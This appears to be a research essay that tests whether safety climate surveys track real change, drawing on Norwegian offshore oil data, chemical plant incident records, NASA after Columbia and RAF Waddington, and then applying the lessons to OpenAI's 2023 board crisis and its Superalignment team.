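Mathisen and colleagues averaged safety climate scores by facility and found a significant improvement from 2007 to 2019, except among people who had experienced both changes. The plain average of all responses rose much less, from 3.98 to 4.01. Comparing only 2007 and 2019 would miss the fall of about 0.2 points between 2013 and 2017.

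In the first part of that fall, from 2013 to 2015, the overall average dropped even though the score rose in all four groups, because the share of staff in the lowest-scoring group jumped from 17% to 60%. From 2015 to 2017, that share shrank slightly, but the group's score fell by 0.23 points.

The gap between staff with both changes and staff with neither was slow to widen. In autumn 2015, about a year after the cuts began, it was 0.26, almost exactly what it had been in 2013. The harm may have built up slowly, or the newly affected workplaces may have started with a better safety climate, which hid the first losses. Hart Energy reported that Anne Myhrvold, the regulator's director-general, could not point to a direct link between the 2015 results and the changes in the industry, and wanted to see whether the results were temporary.

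### Downsizing, restructuring and two different scores

Mathisen and colleagues also calculated an index of the general work environment from 13 questions about workload, control over one's work, rest, and support from supervisors and colleagues. They concluded that downsizing hurt safety climate more than restructuring did, while restructuring hurt the work environment more. This is the most useful result for validating a safety survey, because if the survey only measured employees' general mood, both indices would probably show the same pattern.

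The evidence is stronger for one half of the conclusion than for the other. The table shows how far each group scored below staff who had experienced neither change.

| Year | Safety climate: downsizing only | Safety climate: restructuring only | Work environment: downsizing only | Work environment: restructuring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 2009 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
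| 2011 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2013 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2015 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2017 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2019 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Restructuring was associated with a larger gap in work environment scores than downsizing in every round. For safety climate, downsizing had the larger gap only in 2009, 2011 and 2013. The two gaps were equal in 2017, and the gap for restructuring was slightly larger in 2015 and 2019. A safer reading is that restructuring was associated with lower scores on both indices, while downsizing alone was clearly associated with lower safety climate scores from 2009 onwards but only weakly with lower work environment scores.

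Mathisen and colleagues predicted the result for the work environment. They predicted no difference between the two kinds of change for safety climate, so the safety climate result still needs testing on new data. They suggest that downsizing removes people who know how to work safely, along with knowledge that nobody has written down.

Some of the pattern may simply reflect what the wording of the questions led people to think about when they answered. The restructuring question was about changes to respondents' own work, and most of the work environment questions were also about their own work. The downsizing question was about the workplace, as were most of the safety climate statements whose scores changed.

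### Did the cuts lower the scores?

The same people reported both the event and the score. A worker who is angry with management may be more likely both to remember a minor reorganization and to say that production comes before safety. Using company records of redundancies and reorganizations would have removed this problem, at least for the event.

Workplaces that went through cuts may also have had a worse safety climate to begin with. Staff who reported both changes already scored 0.27 points lower in 2013, before the oil price fell. By 2017 the gap had grown by 0.18 points, to 0.45. That increase is a better guess at what this shock added than the full gap, but it is still rough, because most of the people in the 2017 group would not have been in it in 2013.

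The survey is anonymous and does not follow individuals, so it cannot show how their answers changed. The workforce did change. Among respondents, the share with more than 20 years in the industry rose from 22% in 2013 to 29% in 2017, and the share with up to two years fell from 7% to 2%. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Trends in risk level in the Norwegian petroleum activity* (2018) notes that many companies used length of service to decide whom to make redundant. If veterans are more critical than newcomers, this shift in experience alone would lower the average. Only 31.3% of the estimated offshore workforce answered in 2017, although the mix of respondents was fairly stable.

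Mathisen and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of individual data by following facilities. This meant dropping 31,079 responses from 2013 to 2019 that named no workplace, several workplaces or one that the regulator could not identify. Those four rounds contain 33,377 responses, so only about 2,300 were left if the reported figures are right. The group averages in the tables are stronger evidence because they do not require a named workplace.

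### Interviews, accidents and maintenance records

To find out why the scores had fallen, Aalberg and colleagues interviewed 103 people at seven sites. Drilling crews complained of a "stopwatch mentality", in which managers told them to take the time to work safely but then timed them on small tasks and criticized them for falling behind. Senior drilling staff disagreed, saying the targets helped crews learn and stayed within safe limits. Other interviewees worried about thinner staffing and changes to maintenance. These complaints matched the survey statements whose scores had fallen furthest. Each structured interview began with open questions before the researchers showed people the survey results, so the complaints were not just a response to those results. However, the companies chose most of the interviewees.

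The interviews also suggested that employees' mood had affected the scores. Scores for the physical work environment had fallen too, which puzzled most interviewees because some sites had improved the lighting and reduced noise. They thought the lower scores reflected colleagues' discontent and uncertainty about the organizational changes.

Fear of losing one's job does not explain the safety climate scores well, though. Aalberg and colleagues report that job insecurity rose sharply from 2013 to 2015 and then eased, whereas safety climate fell mostly after 2015. *Decreased Job Security Without Change in Safety During Hydrocarbon Industry Recession* (Sætrevik, Ørbeck and colleagues, 2020) reports separate surveys of maritime workers in the same industry, who felt less secure in their jobs in 2017 than in 2013 but whose safety climate scores did not change. This suggests that safety scores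 need not follow job worries, although the surveys may have been too insensitive to detect a real decline.

The industry's accident records for 2017 were mixed. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway counted 32 near misses that could have become major accidents, the fewest since the project began. Serious injuries rose from 17 to 27, though the rate was not unusual compared with the previous ten years. Workers said they had reported only 84% of their injuries to a manager or nurse, down from 92% in 2015, so injury counts may have become less complete as the safety climate worsened.

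The survey may have given an early warning. *The art of measuring nothing* (Lofquist, 2010) describes a reorganization of Norwegian air traffic services in which pilots and controllers thought safety had declined, though incident figures did not change. Accident investigators observed at the time that when such changes harm safety, accidents seldom follow for several years. But in the oil industry, the number of serious near misses was still at the same level in 2025, according to Havtil. Companies may have acted on the warning, or the risk of a major accident may never have risen as much as workers feared.

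Maintenance allows a closer comparison, and the survey scores and maintenance records moved in opposite directions twice. In 2017, 51% of offshore respondents agreed that deficient maintenance had made safety worse, yet the amount of outstanding repair work had dropped significantly. By 2025, the figure was a little over 40%, according to Havtil, while the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities had nearly doubled in a year. The records may be no more accurate than the workers' answers, because a company can shrink its backlog by planning less maintenance, and interviewees had complained about changes to the maintenance programmes.

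Several of the survey's safety climate indices dipped in 2021, returned to roughly their 2019 levels in 2023 and were mostly stable in 2025. Respondents still answer questions about downsizing and reorganization, so researchers could repeat the comparison with three more rounds of data.

### Predictions for AI developers

Closing a team at an AI developer resembles restructuring, because tasks and reporting lines change even if everybody stays. A wave of departures resembles downsizing. The Norwegian results suggest some predictions that researchers could write down before such an event:

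- Departures lower safety climate but have little effect on scores for workload and control over one's work.
- Closing a team lowers both.
- A closure followed by departures lowers safety climate more than either event alone.
- Statements about managers' priorities fall further than statements about the respondent's own conduct.

The analogy between departures and downsizing is the weaker one. Norwegian companies chose to cut jobs, whereas a safety researcher chooses to resign, perhaps because the safety climate has already deteriorated. The departure would then be a result of the decline rather than its cause. An AI company may also be hiring rapidly while its safety staff leave, so a question about workforce reductions would miss those departures. The survey would have to ask about safety staff specifically.

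Oil workers can also see many of the hazards they are asked about. Drill-floor workers told Aalberg and colleagues that people were stepping into the danger zone around moving equipment more often than before. An engineer at an AI company may not know that another team has cut a safety test short, and may judge the company's priorities mainly from news, rumours and what leaders say. This would make it harder to tell a change in safety climate from a change in mood. A "don't know" option on statements about testing would at least show how many respondents had any basis for an answer.

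## Safety scores after accidents at chemical plants and at NASA

The Norwegian survey is run only every two years, so it cannot show how soon scores change after an event or how long the change lasts. Records from a multinational chemical company give a rough idea of the timing. In NASA's surveys after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, scores went up, which raises a different problem.

### How long serious incidents affect the scores

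In 2007 the chemical company sent its employees a survey with eight statements on safety climate. One was that site managers are strict about working safely even when work falls behind schedule. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) linked 7,467 responses from 42 sites in 12 countries to more than 14,000 incidents in the two years before and two years after the survey.

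The company graded incidents by severity. Minor ones typically needed first aid or caused less than $10,000 of damage. The most severe ones that Bergman and colleagues could analyse included broken bones, cuts that needed stitches, and damage of up to $150,000. Deaths and permanent disabilities were too rare to analyse, so the incidents called "severe" here were well short of disasters.

Bergman and colleagues measured each link as a share of variance explained. Variance here measures how widely safety climate scores differed between sites. If incident rates explained 100% of it, a site's score could be worked out exactly from its incident rate, and if they explained 0%, the incident rate would be no help. The shares below are what remains after allowing for other differences between sites, such as region and how hazardous the chemical processes are.

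| Period counted | Severe incidents before the survey | Severe incidents after the survey | Minor incidents before the survey | Minor incidents after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.8% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 months | 2.4% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 months | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 12 months | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| 23 months | 8.0% | 1.0% | 10.3% | 5.2% |

Severe incidents in the month before the survey explained 5.8% of the differences in scores. A site whose rate of severe incidents was one standard deviation higher than expected scored only about 0.05 points lower on the five-point scale. Severe incidents over the five months before the survey explained less than 1% of the differences. That count includes the most recent month, so adding the older incidents hid the effect of the recent ones.

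Over 23 months, however, severe incidents explained 8.0%. Bergman and colleagues suggest that lengthy investigations get people talking about an old accident again, or that money and enthusiasm for new safety rules run out after about a year. The result may also be due to chance. With only 42 sites, they did not rely on significance tests, and none of the simple correlations between scores and yearly incident counts was statistically significant.

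Low scores also predicted severe incidents, but only for about three months. Bergman and colleagues therefore recommend that companies wanting to identify sites at risk of serious incidents run surveys at least every quarter, and possibly every month. The scores still helped to predict minor incidents two years later. Perhaps managers respond to a broken leg but not to small cuts and bruises, so the conditions that cause minor incidents persist. Bergman and colleagues could not check this because the company supplied no data on what managers did after incidents.

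A yearly survey can therefore miss a shock. Suppose an event at an AI developer lowers the safety climate score for four months. If such events happen at random times, a yearly survey will detect about one in three of them, and a survey every two years about one in six. A quarterly survey would detect them all. Eight statements take only a few minutes to answer, so quarterly surveys need not be a great burden.

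The four months are only a guess, though. Closing a safety team might affect scores for much longer than a broken arm does, because the team stays closed. More importantly, Bergman and colleagues compared sites that had recently had severe incidents with sites that had not. The company ran only one survey, so they did not observe any site's score fall after an incident and then recover. The sites with incidents may have had a worse safety climate all along.

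*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used the same 2007 survey to find which questions are most closely related to incidents. It compared answers to 12 statements about process safety (the safe handling of hazardous chemicals) at 62 sites with the number of incidents at those sites in the year before and the year after the survey. Sites where staff said routine housekeeping was good had fewer chemical spills and releases in both years, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Sites where staff said safety problems were promptly corrected also had fewer releases in both years, at least among the more severe ones. Most of the other statements had little relation to incidents.

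These correlations could easily be partly due to chance. Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for spills and releases. Seven were statistically significant, and about five would be expected by chance alone. The correlations were also about as strong for incidents before the survey as for incidents after it, which suggests lasting differences between sites more than a reaction to incidents. Still, both statements describe things staff can see for themselves. An AI developer could ask whether teams promptly fix the problems found in safety tests.

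### Why a score may fall and then rise

An accident can show staff that their leaders have neglected safety for years. A valid safety climate score should then fall, because staff now think safety matters less to the company than they had believed, even though the neglect is no worse than before. If leaders admit the problem, spend money on it and start acting on warnings, the score should rise again, perhaps above its level before the accident.

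Bergman and colleagues also expect the safety climate to suffer further if managers dismiss an event that staff consider serious, but they think a determined response can offset the damage. Researchers should therefore specify when they expect the score to fall after an accident and what leaders would have to do for it to recover. Otherwise they might reject a good survey because it found no fall a year after the accident, when repairs were well under way.

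### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. That August, the accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture and history had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure. *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Employment and Workplace Safety Subcommittee* (Krause, Stricoff and Bianco, 2008) notes one of the failings the board described, which was that people had to prove a problem existed when managers should have made sure there was none.

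In January 2004, NASA hired the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology (BST) to change its culture, with a target of measurable progress within six months. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) contains the results of its first survey, conducted at 11 locations a year after the Columbia accident. The response rate was 45.2% among NASA's own employees but only 14.4% at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. BST did not survey other contractors.

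NASA scored fairly well compared with 222 other organizations BST had surveyed. It was at the 78th percentile for safety climate and the 62nd for upward communication, which covers how comfortable staff are raising safety concerns with supervisors. Its lowest result, the 46th percentile, was for how much staff felt the organization cared about them. The press saw the results less favourably. CBS News headlined its report *NASA Workers Afraid To Speak Up*, emphasizing the fear that remained.

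Staff who spent most of their time on the space shuttle gave some of the highest ratings. Their average score for safety climate was 4.09 out of 5, level with the space station programme and ahead of the other 16 programmes. Their average of 3.95 for upward communication was the highest of any programme. From these scores alone, the shuttle programme might have looked like one of the safest parts of NASA. BST thought the communication scores might reflect the attention that communication had received in the shuttle programme since the investigation. But shuttle staff may also have given high ratings before the accident, in which case the survey would have failed to detect the problems that the board described.

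Nobody can tell which is right, because NASA had not run an agency-wide culture survey for many years. BST instead asked staff how things such as open communication had changed since the accident, and staff generally reported improvement. Their answers are a poor substitute for an earlier survey, because people may misremember what they used to think, and after a year of safety campaigns they would have known which answer their leaders hoped for.

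BST was cautious about the favourable safety climate because it speculated that the climate had also improved after NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, without a lasting change in the culture.

### The follow-up survey

From April 2004, BST ran a programme at the Glenn and Stennis centres and in two large departments of the Johnson Space Center, which together had about 3,600 staff. Senior managers received personal coaching. Trained observers watched managers at work and told them how well they encouraged open communication and showed interest in employees. Managers also took two days of training and got feedback from the people around them. In September, BST repeated the survey in the same places.

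| Site | Safety climate, February | Upward communication, February | Response rate, February | Response rate, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn | 3.68 | 3.64 | 32.4% | 65.2% |
| Stennis | 3.88 | 3.70 | 45.2% | 71.5% |
| Johnson (two departments) | Above NASA's average | Above NASA's average | 52.6% | 45.8% |

*NASA's safety culture* (ISHN, 2005), a trade magazine account, reports that every score rose at all three sites. Krause and colleagues describe the improvement at Glenn as significant. BST's president said in a press notice, *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*, that the progress was real and faster than many organizations had achieved. But BST was judging its own work and had a commercial interest in a good result.

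Some of the rise at Glenn could come from a change in who answered. Twice as many people answered in September as in February, so if the number of staff was stable, at least half of them were new to the survey. If the newcomers averaged 4.0 for safety climate and everyone else stayed at 3.68, the site's average would rise by 0.16 points without anyone changing their mind. But the newcomers could just as possibly have been the more worried employees, who had been too nervous to take part the first time. In February, people who didn't name their unit scored 0.25 points below the NASA average. Scores at Johnson rose even though fewer people answered, so a growing number of respondents cannot explain the whole pattern.

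The rise in scores for relations between colleagues is harder for BST to explain. BST had left these relations out of the programme because they were already good, and had concentrated on weaker areas such as upward communication. Better managers might have improved relations between colleagues indirectly. But all the scores would also have risen together if staff were in a better mood generally, or wanted to be positive about a programme that everyone was talking about.

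Managers' scores rose more than those of other staff. BST had expected this, because the programme worked mainly with managers and would take time to reach everyone else. But managers had also spent months learning which behaviours BST wanted, and BST had chosen those behaviours partly based on the survey. Their answers could have improved as a pupil's test scores do after coaching, whether or not anything had changed for the engineers under them. The news report *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* quotes a technical assistant on the space station programme as saying that improved communication "doesn't necessarily translate down to our level".

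BST also had no comparison group, although it could have repeated the survey at one of the other eight locations. It therefore could not separate the programme's effects from those of everything else NASA did that year.

### More safety work at a British air base

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry blamed financial pressure and constant reorganization for weakening attention to airworthiness. It made 84 recommendations, including one to create an independent regulator.

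A researcher who had spent 24 years as an aircraft engineer interviewed 30 people at RAF Waddington, a base in eastern England, in early 2011 and did another 21 interviews there in 2016. Most interviewees thought the organization had become safer, but few thought it was as safe as it should be. Across the RAF, staff filed over 1,000 error reports in the year after the inquiry, compared with 10 under an older reporting system in 2008. The new system probably accounts for some of the increase, but managers did learn of previously unknown problems from the reports.

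The people at Waddington also described a growing burden of audits and paperwork. Some said staff spent so much time documenting safety that they had too little left to look for what might go wrong. Waddington had several overlapping reporting systems, too few investigators, and vacancies in important safety posts. Many still felt pressure to get the job done with too few people, and most believed that operational needs would always come before safety. The researcher concluded that the extra bureaucracy might create an illusion of safety.

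These interviews took place at one base, mostly with sergeants and more senior staff, and there were no repeated survey scores to compare them with, so they don't show that a safety survey would have given a misleading result. But a survey could have done so, because staff at Waddington could truthfully have agreed that leaders talk about safety, that procedures are clear and that people report errors, while the staff shortage remained as bad as ever.

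### Telling real repair from a visible programme

AI developers can also respond to criticism with new structures, as OpenAI did when it set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. If survey scores then rise, researchers need to know whether the company has become more careful or only made its safety work more visible.

Researchers can start with a score that the programme should not affect, just as closing a team should not affect satisfaction with pay. In NASA's first survey, staff thought that tight budgets compromised safety. Coaching managers does not change budgets, so if budgets stayed the same, answers about money should have stayed the same too. At an AI developer that had introduced safety training but no extra computing power for safety research, researchers could use the score for resources in the same way.

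If the company has fixed a problem, the people closest to that problem should notice. After an AI developer promises to stop launching models over its safety testers' objections, the testers' answers matter more than those of the managers who made the promise, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

Researchers also need records of what the company did, and should prefer records of results to records of activity. Any programme will increase training attendance and the number of committee meetings. More informative measures are how many of the problems found in safety tests the company fixed before launch, how long the fixes took, and whether it ever delayed a launch because of the problems. The number of concerns that staff raise is ambiguous. At the chemical company, sites with more voluntarily reported "learning events" tended to have lower safety climate scores, whereas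 the RAF welcomed the large increase in reports. The share of concerns investigated and resolved is easier to interpret.

Finally, researchers should repeat the survey after the coaching and the publicity have ended. NASA ran another culture survey in 2007. According to NASA Watch's *NASA 2007 Culture Survey*, senior managers reviewed the findings in January 2008 and decided that they could expect more from the organization on open communication and organizational support, the two areas where NASA had done worst in 2004. The managers may just have raised their standards, but their decision suggests that six months of coaching had not solved the problem.

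## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, nearly every employee threatened to leave, and he returned within days. An event that large might be expected to show up in a responsive survey of safety climate, but how the scores should move depends on what the crisis meant for safety, and there are at least three reasonable accounts of that.

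### From dismissal to review

A nonprofit board governs all of OpenAI's activities. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement contained no examples. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders without shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

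According to Fortune (2023), the executive Brad Lightcap soon told staff in a memo that Altman's firing had nothing to do with the company's safety or security practices. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever was one of the signatories. Silicon Republic counted 599 signatures on the published version, or 78% of the 770 staff, and put the latest total at about 700. By the end of the day, 747 people had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

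The board decided to rehire Altman on 21 November, and Fortune (2023) reported his formal return on 29 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which were based on more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had been entitled to dismiss him but had acted in haste and without hearing his side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI also announced three more directors, an anonymous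 whistleblower hotline and Altman's return to the board. It did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

### How far safety was at issue

Toner's first public comments fit WilmerHale's account. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), she denied that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. In May 2024, though, she and McCauley drew on their time on the board to argue in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

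More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about the board's ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

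Some of the incidents concerned safety reviews. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release of GPT-4 in India before that board had reviewed it as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's firing.

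This evidence has limits. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and covered a dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. In October 2025, he testified that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Altman told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that he was honest and trustworthy. The trial did not resolve the matter. Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft, reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims.

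The two accounts address different questions, so WilmerHale's summary could be accurate and the crisis could still matter for safety. WilmerHale asked whether worries about an unsafe product had caused the firing, while Toner and McCauley were concerned with whether directors could believe what the chief executive told them. A board that cannot rely on the chief executive's account of safety reviews cannot oversee safety properly, even if every product so far has been safe.

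### Three readings of the same event

On one reading, the crisis weakened a check on management. The directors used their strongest power by firing Altman, but he was reinstated within days. According to California Insider, Altman said in a podcast interview that the board could legally fire him but that this had not quite worked in practice, which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. If staff shared this view, their confidence in safety oversight probably fell. They might also have become more reluctant to raise concerns about Altman after seeing what happened to the directors who had acted on theirs.

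However, the old check may have had little value if the directors could not get reliable information. The hotline and the larger board could also have improved oversight.

At the time, most staff seem to have seen the crisis as a fight with a board they distrusted. In their letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They complained that the board had replaced the interim chief executive within two days and had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". If such a board leaves, trust in leaders should rise. Staff may also feel more able to speak up because they challenged the people in charge and won.

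Employees' opinion of the board may have come partly from Altman's side of the dispute. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". A safety climate survey should record that opinion even if it rests on one-sided information.

The remaining possibility is that the crisis was about candour and control, and did not change how OpenAI weighed safety against speed. The board's original statement, Lightcap's memo and WilmerHale's summary all support this. But two directors who joined the board after the staff revolt oversaw WilmerHale's review, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report.

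The table shows how a valid measure should have responded under each interpretation of the crisis. "Trust in leaders" here means trust that they act on safety warnings, not trust in their general honesty, which could have risen or fallen in a dispute about candour.

| Dimension | Weakened check | Distrusted board gone | Dispute about candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against speed | Falls | No change | No change |
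| Trust in leaders | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Willingness to speak up | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Resources for safety | No change at first | No change | No change |

Resources might have fallen later, since there are reports that computing power for safety work grew scarcer after the crisis.

Whatever the score for trust in leaders did, one of the three readings would fit. Suppose that a valid measure moves as the correct reading requires 80% of the time, and shows each of the other two results 10% of the time. Researchers who consider the three readings equally likely should then expect a valid measure to fall with this probability:

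(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 1/3

The probabilities of a rise and of no change are also one third. A useless measure that fell, rose or stayed flat at random would have the same probabilities, so no result could favour the valid measure over it. If the researchers knew which reading was correct, the predicted result would favour the valid measure by 80% to 33%, or 2.4 to 1. The size of the crisis doesn't affect this calculation, so a smaller event with a clear direction would be a better test.

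The readings can also be true together. The crisis may have weakened the board's hold over management and also left most employees relieved and more trusting of their leaders. In that case, a survey whose scores rose in December 2023 would have measured the safety climate correctly, but an outsider would have been wrong to take the rise as a sign of stronger oversight.

That is probably the best guess at what a company-wide survey would have found at the time. Most employees had just demanded Altman's return, and much of the testimony about safety reviews became public only in 2026. But this guess relies on hindsight. Sutskever, who worked with these people every day and wanted Altman removed, testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. Outside researchers are unlikely to have predicted their reaction better.

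Survey questions about "senior leaders" would also have been ambiguous, because Altman, Murati and Shear all held the top job within a few days. An employee who answered on Monday might have had the board in mind, or Shear, or the executives who were fighting to bring Altman back. By December the same words would have meant Altman and his team. The score could have jumped because respondents were rating different people, which is a form of response shift.

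### Rallying around a leader

People often support a leader more strongly when an outside threat appears. Political scientists call the jump in a president's approval during an international crisis a rally effect. At OpenAI, the threat came from the company's own board, and employees had several reasons to unite behind their CEO.

Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board quit. An employee share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was under way, according to Fortune (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board. Employees could therefore expect to lose a great deal of money if Altman stayed away. They also faced social pressure. Staff increasingly pressed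 Sutskever to change sides over the weekend, and anyone who did not sign risked standing out because almost everyone else had.

An anonymous survey removes employees' fear of being seen by colleagues, but not their financial stake or their sense of a common fight. In a hypothetical example, the average score for trust in leaders is 3.6 in October. In December, 40% of staff answer one point higher out of loyalty or relief, which raises the average to 4.0 although nothing about safety has changed. By April the feeling has worn off and the score is back at 3.6. Researchers who compared October with December would report a clear improvement, while those who compared October with April would report no change.

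A rally can also hide damage. If confidence in oversight had fallen enough to lower the average by 0.3 points, the December score would still be 3.7, slightly above its starting level. Once the rally faded, the score would drop to 3.3. Someone who first surveyed staff in December would see a fall of 0.4 points by April and might blame it on something that happened over the winter.

Nobody knows how long such an effect lasts at an AI company. It could fade within weeks of the leader's return, or last until the share sale closes and employees no longer have money at risk.

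### What the staff letter can show

The letter is the best-known behavioural indicator from any AI developer, and its 97% signature rate looks overwhelming. It is good evidence that staff wanted the directors to go and could organize quickly. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he took the threat seriously enough to worry about mass departures.

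The employees' letter is much weaker evidence of trust in Altman, because people signed it for different reasons. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of lying, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. Two people cannot show how common such motives were, but counting signatures does not separate people like them from Altman's most loyal supporters.

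The letter also does not show that 97% of staff would have left. They never had to carry out the threat, and the directors were at first prepared to test it. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarizes a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said they did not want to work for Microsoft, partly because of the money they stood to lose.

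The letter is also weak evidence that OpenAI's staff would speak up about safety concerns. They confronted the board in public, but they did so with hundreds of colleagues, the support of senior executives and a job offer from Microsoft. An engineer who thinks that a safety test was too short may be alone and may have to contradict those same executives.

The signature numbers are hard to use. The share of employees who had signed rose from 78% to 97% within a day, probably because the letter spread quickly and not signing became awkward. Attributing the rise to a change in safety culture would be far-fetched. Only 23 people had not signed by the end of Monday, too few for a useful comparison between teams, and some of them may have been on leave. There is also no earlier letter to compare it with.

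### Surveys that could have separated the readings

A quarterly survey in July and October 2023 would have provided a baseline. A survey during the crisis itself would have been nearly useless, since the leaders changed from one day to the next. Three later dates would have been more informative:

- **Mid-December 2023**, two weeks after Altman's formal return, when staff had had time to discuss what it meant.
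- **Late February 2024**, when a rally might have faded but WilmerHale's findings were not yet public.
- **April 2024**, after the findings and before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May.

A rise in trust that had disappeared by February would suggest a rally. If trust stayed higher through April, the departure of a distrusted board would be a more plausible explanation. The effect of a weakened check might appear only gradually, as staff saw how the new board handled disputes over launches.

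The questions would have had to name the board and the chief executive separately. Staff could have rated these statements from 1 to 5, with a "don't know" option:

- *The board could stop an unsafe launch even if the chief executive objected.* Agreement should fall if the crisis weakened a check on management.
- *I trust the directors to make good decisions about safety.* Agreement should rise if staff were glad to be rid of the old board.
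- *Executives give the board accurate information about safety tests.* In a dispute about candour, this score could change while the other safety scores stayed the same.
- *When a safety test and a launch date conflict, the launch date moves.* A fall would be hard to explain as a mere dispute about candour.
- *I am proud to work at OpenAI.* If trust in leaders rose and fell together with pride, a rally would be the likely cause.

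Scores for the first two statements could move in opposite directions, which would suggest that staff trusted the new directors more but thought those directors had less power. If the check on management had weakened, scores should have fallen more among people who work on safety reviews than among other staff.

The pressure to sign the letter is harder to ask about, because few people like to admit giving in to it. A list experiment could help. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I signed mainly because colleagues would have noticed if I hadn't." Averages of 2.0 and 2.3 would suggest that about 30% of staff signed under pressure, without revealing which ones. But the method needs many respondents. Even with 300 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1,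 the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 46%.

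## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024

Six months after the board crisis of November 2023, OpenAI closed the team it had created to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Safety researchers visibly lost resources and status, so the direction in which a valid safety climate score should have moved is clearer than it was for the board crisis. The timing is less clear, because one of the team's leaders described a decline that had begun well before the closure.

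### The team and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

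The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it set no yearly schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In August 2024, after questions from five US senators, Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

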